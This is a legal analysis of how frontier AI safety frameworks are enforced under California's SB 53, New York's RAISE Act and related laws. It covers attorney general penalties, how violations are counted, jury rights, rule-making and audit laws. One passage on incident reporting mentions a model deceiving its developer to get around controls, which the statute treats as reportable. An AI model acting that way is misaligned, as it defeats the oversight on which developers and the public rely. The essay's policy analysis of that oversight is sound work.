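# Enforcing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Through Attorneys General and Civil Penalties

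## Public enforcement, private lawsuits and how a legal duty gets its meaning

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models explains how it assesses and limits the catastrophic risks those models could pose. The major developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, but California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to do so. In all three states, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, is responsible for seeking penalties from companies that fail to comply, and nobody else has a general right to sue. This affects how the duty is interpreted as well as how often companies pay penalties, because judges in the United States determine much of a statute's detailed meaning, and they rule only on disputes that someone brings to them.

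California's statute, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The duty falls on large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. From here on, "framework duty" means the duty to publish a framework and, where the statute includes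 it, the duty to comply with it.

Unlike a driver, who must obey a speed limit set by the state, a developer under SB 53 writes the framework it has to comply with. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model). The developer has to describe its own approach to each topic. It can also change the framework later if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

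Suppose a company writes that it will apply stronger safeguards before releasing any model that gives "meaningful" help to someone building a biological weapon. Its testers then disagree about whether a new model has reached that point, and the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. Whether the company complied depends on what "meaningful" required on the day of release. The legislature could not have settled that, because it never saw the sentence. The staff who wrote it may have left the word vague on purpose, since nobody knew what the next tests would show. Until someone with authority decides what the word required, the company acts on its own interpretation.

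### Who can sue, and what they can win

Legislatures have three main ways to put force behind a statute, and they often combine them.

A public official such as an attorney general can enforce a statute, deciding whether to investigate and sue, with taxpayers covering the cost. The official usually seeks a civil penalty, which is money the defendant pays to the state for breaking a statute. The state does not need a criminal conviction or proof that anyone suffered a loss. That suits the framework duty, since a company could ignore its own safety procedures for a year without hurting anybody. Under SB 53, the penalty can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Some other statutes also let the official ask for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) or for restitution, which returns money to the people who lost it.

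An attorney general can issue opinions on what a law means as well as enforce it. These opinions are advisory and do not bind courts, but they can still deter conduct. In the California Court of Appeal case *State of California v. Superior Court (St. Mary's Catholic Church)* (1986), a church wanted to use an electronic bingo system. The church and its co-plaintiff alleged that the city had threatened to prosecute based on two opinions from the attorney general's office.

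An agency with rule-making power can define a vague legal term before anyone is accused of breaking the law. It proposes a rule, takes public comments and then issues a regulation with the force of law. Its officials decide which cases to bring, and its budget pays for them. Depending on the statute, they can win penalties or corrective orders, sometimes in a hearing inside the agency.

Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general write rules defining terms such as "frontier model", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes to those definitions, and the legislature decides whether to enact them. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of safety incidents, can adopt regulations, but only to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place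 of California's. SB 53 therefore gives no state body the power to make rules defining what it means to comply with a framework.

The remaining way to enforce a statute is a private right of action, which lets private people sue over a breach. The plaintiff decides when to sue and normally pays for a lawyer even after winning, unless the lawyer works for a share of the proceeds or the statute makes the losing side pay. The plaintiff may win compensation for losses, an injunction or, under some statutes, a fixed sum per violation.

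A statutory duty does not automatically give private parties the right to sue over it. In *Gananian v. Wagstaffe* (2011), the California Court of Appeal treated the existence of a duty as "only half the equation" and whether a private plaintiff may enforce it as a separate question. SB 53 contains one private right of action, for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A safety employee fired for reporting a suspected breach can sue the developer, and the judge can award attorney's fees if the employee wins. But the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer broke the law, so a court could resolve the case without deciding what the framework required.

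Some statutes combine public and private enforcement. Under California's Political Reform Act, which covers officials' conflicts of interest, a citizen first asks the public prosecutor to sue. If the prosecutor declines or does not answer within 120 days, the citizen may file the case. This allows a case to go ahead even when the prosecutor lacks interest or staff, which can prevent enforcement under a statute that lets only one official sue.

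The attorney general, other public prosecutors and private plaintiffs can all enforce California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a general statute on business conduct. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", which covers a practice that breaks another law, is unfair without breaking one, or is likely to deceive the public. The word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs sue under the UCL over violations of other statutes. A private plaintiff can generally get an injunction and restitution but no damages, according to the California Supreme Court's summary in *Clark v. Superior Court* (2010). The attorney general can get an injunction, restitution and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. Since voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff must also have suffered an injury and lost money or property through the unfair competition. That restriction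 does not apply to the attorney general or other public prosecutors, as the law firm Horvitz & Levy notes.

### From a complaint to a precedent

Jeffrey Gananian's lawsuit is a useful example because it ran from start to finish. In April 2009 he filed a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit by stating the facts and the law the defendant allegedly broke. He accused a California school district of misusing bond money. He then added a claim against the county's district attorney and eventually argued that a section of the education code obliged prosecutors to pursue his allegations.

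The district attorney responded with a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. A defendant who demurs argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every alleged fact were true. The judge decides only whether the complaint is sufficient, a limit that the California Supreme Court stressed in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores*. If the complaint survives, the two sides exchange evidence and the court eventually rules on the merits, meaning what happened and whether it broke the law. Gananian's claim against the district attorney did not survive, and he appealed. In October 2011 the California Court of Appeal published an opinion in which it read the disputed section as "a statement of legislative preference, not as a command".

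That opinion is a precedent, a court's interpretation of the law that later courts must or may follow. California's trial judges have to follow published opinions of the Court of Appeal, so the interpretation also binds people with no connection to Gananian or his school district. An appellate court in another state may find the opinion persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges.

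A case can set a precedent without a trial or a winning plaintiff. In *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp* (2003), a company sued after losing the compensation it had expected from a military sale to Korea, and it demanded the profits that Lockheed Martin had made instead. The trial court dismissed the complaint on demurrer. On appeal, the California Supreme Court ruled that an individual plaintiff cannot recover a defendant's profits in this way under the UCL, and later plaintiffs have had to plan around that ruling. A single motion could similarly settle a point of interpretation about the framework duty for the whole industry in California, provided that the defendant contests the point, the opponent is willing to keep litigating, and the decision is properly appealed.

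An authoritative reading of SB 53 also requires a real dispute, so an attorney general cannot get that reading just by asking the judges. An attorney general once asked the California Supreme Court to advise the state's clerks, sheriffs and marshals on how a recent ruling affected the seizure of property before judgment. The court refused because giving advisory opinions is not among its functions.

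Most disputes settle well before an appeal. How much law a dispute produces depends on when it settles.

| When the parties settle | What remains |
|---|---|
| During an investigation, before any complaint | The company's promises, if the attorney general publishes them. No judge has looked at the dispute. |
| After the complaint, before a ruling | The attorney general's allegations and the agreed terms. The allegations stay untested. |
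| After a ruling on a motion to dismiss | One trial judge's view of whether the alleged facts could break the law. |
| After a ruling on the merits | A trial judge's findings and reasoning, which other judges may read but need not follow. |
| During an appeal, before the opinion | Usually the trial court's ruling and nothing more. |

The two kinds of settlement that matter most here are assurances and consent judgments. An assurance is a written promise to an attorney general that ends an investigation, usually without a lawsuit. It binds the company that signs it, and it binds the attorney general to whatever the office promised in return. If the company breaks its promise, the attorney general generally has to go to court to do anything about it. A consent judgment comes after a complaint, when the parties agree on terms and a judge enters them as a court order. It is much stronger than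 an assurance because a company that disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court. But the judge has normally not decided whether the company broke the law, and the company often expressly denies that it did.

Neither document binds a competitor with a similarly worded framework. The competitor's lawyers will read such a document and may advise the company to act as if it applied, but they can still argue in court that the attorney general had the law wrong. A deal with one public enforcer also doesn't necessarily bind another. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court*, the California Supreme Court describes a 1979 appellate decision, *People v. Hy-Lond Enterprises*, as holding that a district attorney enforcing the UCL cannot limit the powers of the attorney general or other public agencies.

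### Why courts seldom order an attorney general to sue

If only one official can bring a case and that official declines, asking a judge to order the official to sue almost never works. Courts rarely review how an enforcer uses prosecutorial discretion, which is the freedom to choose whether, whom and for what to sue, in civil cases as well as criminal ones. A government lawyer has to ask both whether someone broke the law and "whether action is justified under all the facts", as the California Supreme Court put it in *Wilson v. Sharp* (1954).

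*City of Campbell v. Mosk*, a 1961 decision of the California Court of Appeal, is a leading authority in the state. San Jose had annexed land under a procedure allowed only where fewer than twelve registered voters lived. The neighbouring city of Campbell said that more than twelve lived there. Because the annexation was complete, Campbell needed the attorney general's permission to challenge it in court, and the attorney general, Stanley Mosk, refused.

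Mosk's own opinion conceded that it was "possible, if not probable" that enough voters lived on the land to rule out the procedure, and that the dispute raised a substantial issue of law. He refused because the suit would have drawn three public bodies into expensive litigation over nothing of great substance, because nobody had lodged a formal protest, and because most residents apparently favoured the annexation. The court upheld the refusal, even though the statute provided that the attorney general "must bring the action" whenever he had reason to believe that a violation of this kind had occurred. It would intervene only if the abuse of discretion were "extreme and clearly indefensible". An open legal question fell far short of that standard, and in the court's view the discretion existed to deal with such questions.

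That last point is the one that matters for the framework duty. The attorney general can weigh an unresolved dispute about what a framework requires, but has no obligation to take it to a judge.

The wording of the test comes from *Lamb v. Webb* (1907), a California Supreme Court case about a county election. The majority treated the attorney general's refusal as a judgment that the evidence was too weak. Chief Justice Beatty wrote in dissent that the attorney general had accepted the alleged facts and refused only because of his view of the law, and that the court had never decided whether that view was correct. If Beatty was right about the record, the attorney general's legal opinion settled the matter without any judge reviewing it.

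The reason for this restraint is partly constitutional. Suing is an executive function, and judges who direct it risk exercising another branch's power. In the bingo case, the California Court of Appeal relied on this separation of powers when it refused to let a trial judge force the attorney general into the lawsuit as a defendant. Another reason is that an office with a fixed budget and limited staff cannot pursue every complaint, and a court that forced one case on it would be taking lawyers away from another.

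These decisions don't match SB 53 exactly, because none involved a demand that an attorney general file a civil penalty case, and *Campbell* concerned permission for someone else's suit. But the differences probably make a court even less likely to order the attorney general to sue under SB 53, which has no counterpart to the "must bring the action" language that failed to help Campbell.

A legislature can write a stronger command. In *Board of Supervisors v. Simpson* (1951), the California Supreme Court considered a statute under which a district attorney "must" sue to close a house of prostitution whenever the county's board of supervisors directed him to. The board directed the district attorney to sue, he did not, and the court upheld an order compelling him to do so. SB 53 does not authorize any board, governor or citizen to direct the attorney general to sue.

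## California's SB 53: a penalty only the attorney general can seek

The penalties in SB 53 rest on two sentences, which make up the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large frontier developer is liable if it does any of these things:

- fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that the statute requires
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about how it follows its framework
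- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

The penalty depends on "the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The state recovers it "in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General".

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish its framework and, by the day it releases each new frontier model, a transparency report on that model. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Because these documents must be "compliant," a framework that covers only nine of the ten required topics would still expose the company to a penalty.

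A developer normally has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most such incidents involve actual death, injury or other serious harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could therefore skip its own safety tests for a long time without having an incident to report, and the state would have to rely on the company's duty to comply with its framework.

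Some duties in SB 53 carry no penalty. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model still has to publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it faces no penalty under section 22757.15, which applies only to large developers. The section also doesn't clearly penalize a large developer that destroys the unredacted version of a published document before the required five years are up.

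The words "civil action" mean that the attorney general has to file a lawsuit and cannot just issue a fine. The word "only" excludes district attorneys and city attorneys as well as private plaintiffs, a difference from the UCL. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said of an earlier version at a hearing that "the only enforcement lies with the Attorney General", according to CalMatters' transcript. But the restriction applies only to the penalty "described in this section". Under another provision, SB 53 does not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so the attorney general keeps any other claims the office already had.

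### How many violations is one skipped test?

The legislature capped the penalty per violation but did not define how to count violations. Different ways of counting can change the maximum total penalty by a factor of a hundred.

Suppose a framework commits a developer to having outside experts test every new model for dangerous biological capabilities before release. The developer releases three models without the test, on days 1, 21 and 41 of a 60-day period, and leaves all three available until the period ends. The table shows the maximum penalty for failing to comply with the framework, and compares each total with the $500 million revenue threshold and with the revenue of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, Reuters (2026) cited one source who put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July.

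| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step the developer skipped | 1 | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.0015% |
| Each release without the test | 3 | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.005% |
| Each day of the period | 60 | $60 million | 12% | 0.09% |
| Each day for each available model | 120 | $120 million | 24% | 0.18% |

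A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $60 million in about eight hours. Counting each day as a separate violation would seriously hurt a company barely over the revenue threshold, but for the biggest developers, even the largest total in the table is less than a day's revenue.

Counting by release seems most natural, because the developer promised a test before each release and broke that promise three times. A daily count would better fit a promise to do something continuously, such as guarding model weights against theft. So the framework's wording probably affects the size of the penalty as well as whether there was a breach. A developer that promises to "maintain a testing programme" has arguably made one commitment, however many models it releases. An attorney general who wanted a higher count could point to the legislature's instruction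 that courts construe SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes. The developer could answer that the legislature would have written "per day" if it had wanted a daily count.

The number of violations also grows if the company covers up the skipped tests. Each transparency report has to summarize the steps the developer took to fulfil its framework. If the developer knowingly made the false claim in all three reports that the outside experts had tested the model, the attorney general could allege three misleading statements on top of the three skipped tests. That would bring the maximum penalty, counted per release, to $6 million.

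Multiplying the number of violations by the cap gives the maximum penalty, but a judge may award far less. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court* (Cantil-Sakauye, 2020), four district attorneys had sued a company that ran a loan repayment service under the UCL and California's false advertising law, alleging that it misled borrowers about its fees and their likely savings. The company told the California Supreme Court that it faced more than $19.25 billion in penalties, which at $2,500 each would mean 7.7 million violations. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye called that "hyperbole". The prosecutors had asked for no specific sum, and trial courts have broad but not unlimited discretion to choose a reasonable one. In a separate federal case over the company's marketing, a judge had imposed penalties of more than $7 million.

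The UCL lists factors for a judge to consider when setting a penalty, but SB 53 provides only "severity" and does not define it. If a developer skipped a test and the model turned out to be harmless, one judge might treat the violation as minor, while another might treat it as serious because the company released the model without knowing whether it was harmless. SB 53 also sets no minimum penalty, so a developer found to have broken its framework could pay very little.

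### Orders to comply, warnings and guidance

Section 22757.15 provides only for monetary penalties. If a developer pays $1 million and keeps skipping the test, the section does not expressly allow a judge to order it to comply. Another part of the act does expressly allow an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger to seek an injunction. A developer would therefore argue that the legislature deliberately left injunctions out of the penalty section.

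The attorney general can probably still seek an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which authorizes them against unlawful business practices. As Cantil-Sakauye recounts, California law before 1933 barred courts from granting an injunction to enforce a penalty, and the legislature created the UCL's predecessor by adding an exception to that rule for unfair competition. An attorney general who wanted a developer to run a missing test, and not just pay for having missed it, would likely plead a UCL claim alongside the SB 53 penalty.

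SB 53 gives developers no right to cure, which would let them avoid a penalty by fixing a violation within a set period. The attorney general could sue on the first day of a breach, without warning. The office could also choose to warn the developer first, and a developer that fixed the problem quickly would have a good argument that the violation was not severe. But the statute sets no deadline or procedure for fixing violations, so whether a company gets a second chance depends on the office.

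The attorney general's office can't issue binding guidance on what compliance requires because the legislature removed the rule-making power that earlier drafts included. Any guidance the office published now would indicate to developers how it was likely to use its discretion, and a judge could disagree with it.

### One year to sue, and probably a jury

The attorney general may have only one year to seek the penalty. California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 340* gives the state one year to sue for a penalty owed to it under a statute. SB 53 sets no limitation period of its own, and its penalty, which only the state can recover, appears to fall under section 340. The legislature has written a separate rule for some other civil penalties, *California § 338.1*, but last amended it in 2023, two years before passing SB 53.

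A year is a short time to discover and sue over a breach that happens inside a company. Suppose a developer skips a test in March 2026 and an employee tells the attorney general about it in April 2027. If the year runs from the breach, the claim has already expired. If it runs from the day the office learned of the breach, the attorney general has until April 2028 to sue. Section 340's wording on state penalties doesn't settle which date applies. Even if the year runs from the breach, the attorney general can still sue over the most recent twelve months if each day without the test is a new violation. A single violation on the release date may be too old to sue over.

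It is also uncertain whether a judge or a jury would decide if the developer broke its framework. California's constitution preserves jury trials for the kinds of civil case that had them in 1850, which were mainly claims for money. That right doesn't cover "equitable" cases, in which a judge has broad discretion to decide what fairness requires and often orders someone to do or stop doing something. In the loan repayment case, the company demanded a jury because the prosecutors wanted penalties. The Court of Appeal agreed with the company, but the California Supreme Court reversed.

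Cantil-Sakauye reasoned that the UCL and the false advertising law set broad standards that an experienced judge must apply flexibly. Both laws also let the government seek injunctions and restitution along with penalties. Cases under them are therefore primarily equitable, and a judge tries them without a jury. She expressly limited the holding to those two laws.

Justice Leondra Kruger, joined by two other justices, agreed with the result but wrote separately that government lawsuits for civil penalties generally carry a right to a jury. She compared the UCL with the federal law in *Tull v. United States* (1987), where the dispute was whether a landowner had put fill into wetlands without a permit. In that case, a jury was needed to find facts and apply a legal standard to them, while the judge set the amount of the penalty.

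A lawsuit for SB 53 penalties alone looks more like the wetlands case, because the only remedy is money and the main dispute would be whether the developer did what its framework required. The developer would have a strong claim to have a jury decide that question, while the judge would decide how severe the violation was. The best argument against a jury is that deciding what a vague safety promise required takes the same kind of judgment as deciding what is "unfair". That argument is weaker when the promise is specific, such as a promise to run a test before every release. Adding a UCL claim for an injunction would complicate the case, because a judge would try that claim.

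A jury trial would probably produce less law than a trial by a judge alone, who would normally give reasoned findings. Juries usually return a verdict without giving reasons, so a jury could find that a developer broke its framework without others learning why. The judge in a jury trial would still interpret the framework when ruling on pretrial motions and instructing the jury, and an appellate court could review those rulings.

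### How the attorney general would find out

The attorney general's office, like anyone else, can compare a developer's framework with its transparency report on a new model, which must summarize the risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A report that leaves out a test promised in the framework is an obvious place to start an investigation.

Published documents are limited as evidence, though, because the company writes them and can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general a specific right to see the full version on request, so the office would have to use its general investigative powers to seek it.

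Employees are the most direct source of information about violations. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they tell the attorney general about a suspected violation. They are the most likely to know that a test never took place, and they can report it through an existing whistleblower hotline. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual anonymized count and summary of covered employees' reports, which could at least show whether the office is receiving complaints that never lead to lawsuits.

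Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services rather than directly to the attorney general, and the office must review them. Members of the public can also report incidents there, but the office doesn't have to review those reports. It "may" pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Those agencies presumably include the attorney general's office, but no provision requires the Office of Emergency Services to forward anything to it.

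The summaries of risks from internal use are even harder to obtain. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a "specific need to know", and the provision on passing reports to other agencies covers incident reports and employee reports but does not mention these summaries. Only the attorney general can penalize a developer that never sends a summary, but the attorney general may never learn that one is missing unless the Office of Emergency Services or an employee mentions it.

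An earlier version of the bill would have sent incident reports straight to the attorney general, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Sending them to an emergency agency instead makes sense if the purpose is to respond to an emergency, but it means the attorney general, who alone can seek penalties, doesn't automatically see the evidence.

### What SB 1047 would have allowed

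A year before SB 53, the California Legislature passed a broader AI safety bill by the same senator, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. That bill also relied on the attorney general, but it would have provided stronger remedies and more information.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the main penalty applies | After death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or where there is an imminent threat to public safety | After any listed violation, with no harm required |
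| Maximum | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Other remedies against a developer | Injunctions, declarations, damages, punitive damages, attorney's fees and other appropriate relief | None in the penalty section |
| What the attorney general would receive | Safety protocols, yearly audit reports, signed compliance statements and incident reports | Reports from employees who choose to make them |

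SB 1047 mostly covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The maximum penalty for such a model would have been at least $10 million for a first violation and at least $30 million for a later one. If the three untested models in the earlier example had each cost $500 million in computing power, and each skipped test had led to serious harm, the maximum would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for each of the other two, or $350 million in all.

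If the skipped tests had neither hurt anyone nor created an imminent threat, SB 1047 would have allowed no penalty of this kind, while SB 53 would allow one for each violation. SB 53 is broader in that respect because it penalizes the broken promise itself. But the attorney general lost the other remedies, including a declaration, which is a court's formal statement of what the law requires of the parties. A declaration would have let the office ask a court what a safety protocol meant without making the case about money.

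SB 1047 would also have made that dispute easier to resolve. It would have required developers to state the requirements of their safety protocols objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. A developer has to describe its approach to ten topics, and can describe some quite loosely.

The official explanations for the change in 2025 mostly concern the new law's purpose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Newsom convened a working group after the veto to develop a policy framework for frontier models. The legislature then endorsed the group's principles in its findings for SB 53. It wrote that "targeted interventions" should balance the technology's benefits against its risks, that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind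 the frontier, and that its intent was "to create more transparency". Penalties for missing documents, false statements and broken promises fit that purpose better than damages for a catastrophe. But none of the sixteen findings mentions penalties or the attorney general, so the legislature did not explain there why it chose $1 million or left out injunctions.

Industry opposition probably played a part. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that an Assembly committee added mandatory outside audits in July 2025 despite renewed objections from technology companies. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that developers would define and publish their own safety protocols, "and then they will have to follow them". The audits were still in the bill in August, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025).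 After amendments substantial enough to send the bill back to Bauer-Kahan's committee for another hearing, the version that passed in September still required developers to publish and follow their own protocols, but it no longer required outside audits.

### The audit laws of September 2026

California took up outside audits again a year later, when Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. Neither law changes section 22757.15, so the attorney general is still the only person who can seek the penalty, and the violations it covers and its maximum stay the same.

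SB 813 creates a state designation for organizations with expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to write the criteria, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary" framework. No developer has to hire one of these organizations, and failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not by itself create liability.

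SB 813 also provides that if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that the developer had an audit done to one of these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An SB 53 penalty case need not involve any harm, so this rule would not normally apply. The developer could still offer an audit as evidence that it followed its framework, and the judge would decide whether to admit the audit under the ordinary rules of evidence.

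Starting in 2029, the companion law will require anyone who audits the systems an AI developer uses to comply with state law to register with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general. Before removal, the auditor gets written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, which is more than SB 53 guarantees a developer.

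AB 1405 could still affect SB 53 cases indirectly. An audit report must describe whether the company "implemented and adhered to" the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope. The auditor gives the report to the company and does not have to send it to the attorney general, but must keep it and the supporting documents for at least ten years. An investigator could therefore look for an outside auditor's written opinion on whether the company had followed its framework. To write that opinion, the auditor would have to decide what the framework required, possibly years before a judge interpreted it.

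## New York and Illinois: the same route with a supervising office or outside audits

New York and Illinois took most of their wording from SB 53, including its reliance on the attorney general. Unlike California, New York has an office that can write rules, and Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year. The office or an auditor could interpret a framework long before a judge does.

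### New York's penalty clause, before and after the amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass the following year. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The changes, set out in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replace the whole article and take effect on 1 January 2027, so the first version will never apply.

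The pre-amendment text is still online and easy to mistake for current law. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), for instance, shows section 1422 as setting penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In the amended act, section 1422 deals with incident reports, and the penalties are in section 1427.

Under section 1427, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the attorney general "may bring a civil action" for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one, depending on severity. The grounds are the same as California's and include a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. The governor's announcement, as reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, describes lawsuits over missing reports and false statements, but not over a developer's failure to follow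 its framework.

If each release counts as one violation, the three skipped tests in the California example would cost a developer at most $7 million in New York, compared with $3 million in California. The higher maximum applies only if the second and third violations are "subsequent," a term the act doesn't define. The attorney general could argue that the second skipped test is subsequent to the first even when both appear in the same complaint. The developer could argue that a violation is subsequent only if a court has already found an earlier one, which would make all three first violations and lower the maximum to $3 million.

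The developer's reading would also make an early settlement more attractive. A company that settles its first case without admitting a breach would have no violation on its record, so the $1 million cap would still apply to its next case unless the attorney general had made it agree otherwise.

The first version of the act also let the attorney general ask for "injunctive or declaratory relief", but the amendment dropped those words. Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, lists three changes (a narrower scope, lower penalties and a later start) but not this one. California's legislature had dropped the same two remedies between SB 1047 and SB 53, which removed a direct way to ask a judge what a framework required.

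The attorney general may still be able to get an injunction under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which lets the office go to court over persistent fraud or illegality. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law, according to the New York State Senate's *Duties and obligations* (2026). Another article of the General Business Law, published by the New York State Senate, explicitly treats repeated violations as persistent illegality and lets the attorney general seek an injunction against them. The RAISE Act has no such provision. A developer would argue that the legislature knew how to write one and instead took injunctions out. The attorney general would answer that repeatedly breaking a statute is illegal even without such a provision. That answer seems fairly strong if a developer keeps breaking its framework, but much weaker if it did so only once.

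The attorney general could also try New York's general law on business practices. On the same day that Governor Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, she signed a law extending the attorney general's powers to unfair and abusive practices (Cubita and Turetsky, 2026, *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act*).

Section 1427 expressly denies private parties a right to sue under the act. Unlike SB 53, it has no clause that lets only a named official bring the action. This probably matters little, since the act doesn't authorize a district attorney or a city to seek the penalty either.

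### What the office in the Department of Financial Services can do

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is responsible for implementing the RAISE Act. It is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In September 2026, DIGIT had just made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Existing department staff were already working on the law.

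Accounts of the law give different impressions of whether this office can punish a developer. The governor's announcement mentions penalties only in connection with the attorney general, while Morrison Foerster describes the office as overseeing "implementation and enforcement". The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that when the state opened its registration portal in November, a spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against companies that failed to register.

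Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer must file a statement giving its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and must pay a share of the cost of administering the act. If it doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information in the statement, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. At that rate, a developer would have to stay unregistered for about two years and nine months to owe $1 million. The office can also collect any unpaid costs. It can fine a developer without going to court, but only over registration, not for breaking its framework.

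The office's power to write rules is much more important. According to the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), the office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The usual process of proposal and public comment applies, as Justia's *Rule Making Procedure* (2022) shows.

Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test "each new model" for dangerous biological capabilities before release. The experts test a nearly finished version in May. The developer then trains the model for three more weeks and releases it in June without another test. The developer thinks it kept its promise, but one of the experts disagrees because the extra training might have given the model dangerous capabilities.

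In California, that disagreement stays unresolved until the attorney general sues and a judge rules, or the two sides settle. In New York, the office could try to resolve it with a rule that a test counts only if the experts ran it on the version the developer released. From then on, developers would know which tests count, and the attorney general would only have to prove what happened in May and June.

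The office might not have the power to reinterpret a promise the developer wrote. The developer would argue that a power to implement the act doesn't extend to reinterpreting a company's own document. The office would have a stronger case for a rule about what a framework must contain. According to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten topics, and a rule could specify how much detail is enough. It could require a developer to state which version of a model it will test and how much further training would require a new test. A framework without that information would arguably no longer be a "compliant document", and the attorney general could seek a penalty for that reason alone.

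A developer that objected to a rule could challenge it in court, which would bring the act before a judge even if the attorney general never filed a case. But the judge would mainly consider whether the office had the authority to adopt the rule and a reasonable basis for it, so the decision might not explain what any particular framework required.

The office can also influence frameworks without writing rules. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will work with the office to review the frameworks companies submit. If a reviewer tells a developer that a passage is too vague, the developer will probably rewrite it, and its competitors may never hear about the conversation.

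The RAISE Act gives rule-making to the office and enforcement to the attorney general. The office reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints, while voters elect the attorney general. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a law on social media feeds, gives the attorney general rule-making power as well, according to the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2024). Under the RAISE Act, the attorney general could leave a strict rule from the office unenforced, or sue over a promise that no rule covers. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so specialists in both offices may soon be reading the same frameworks.

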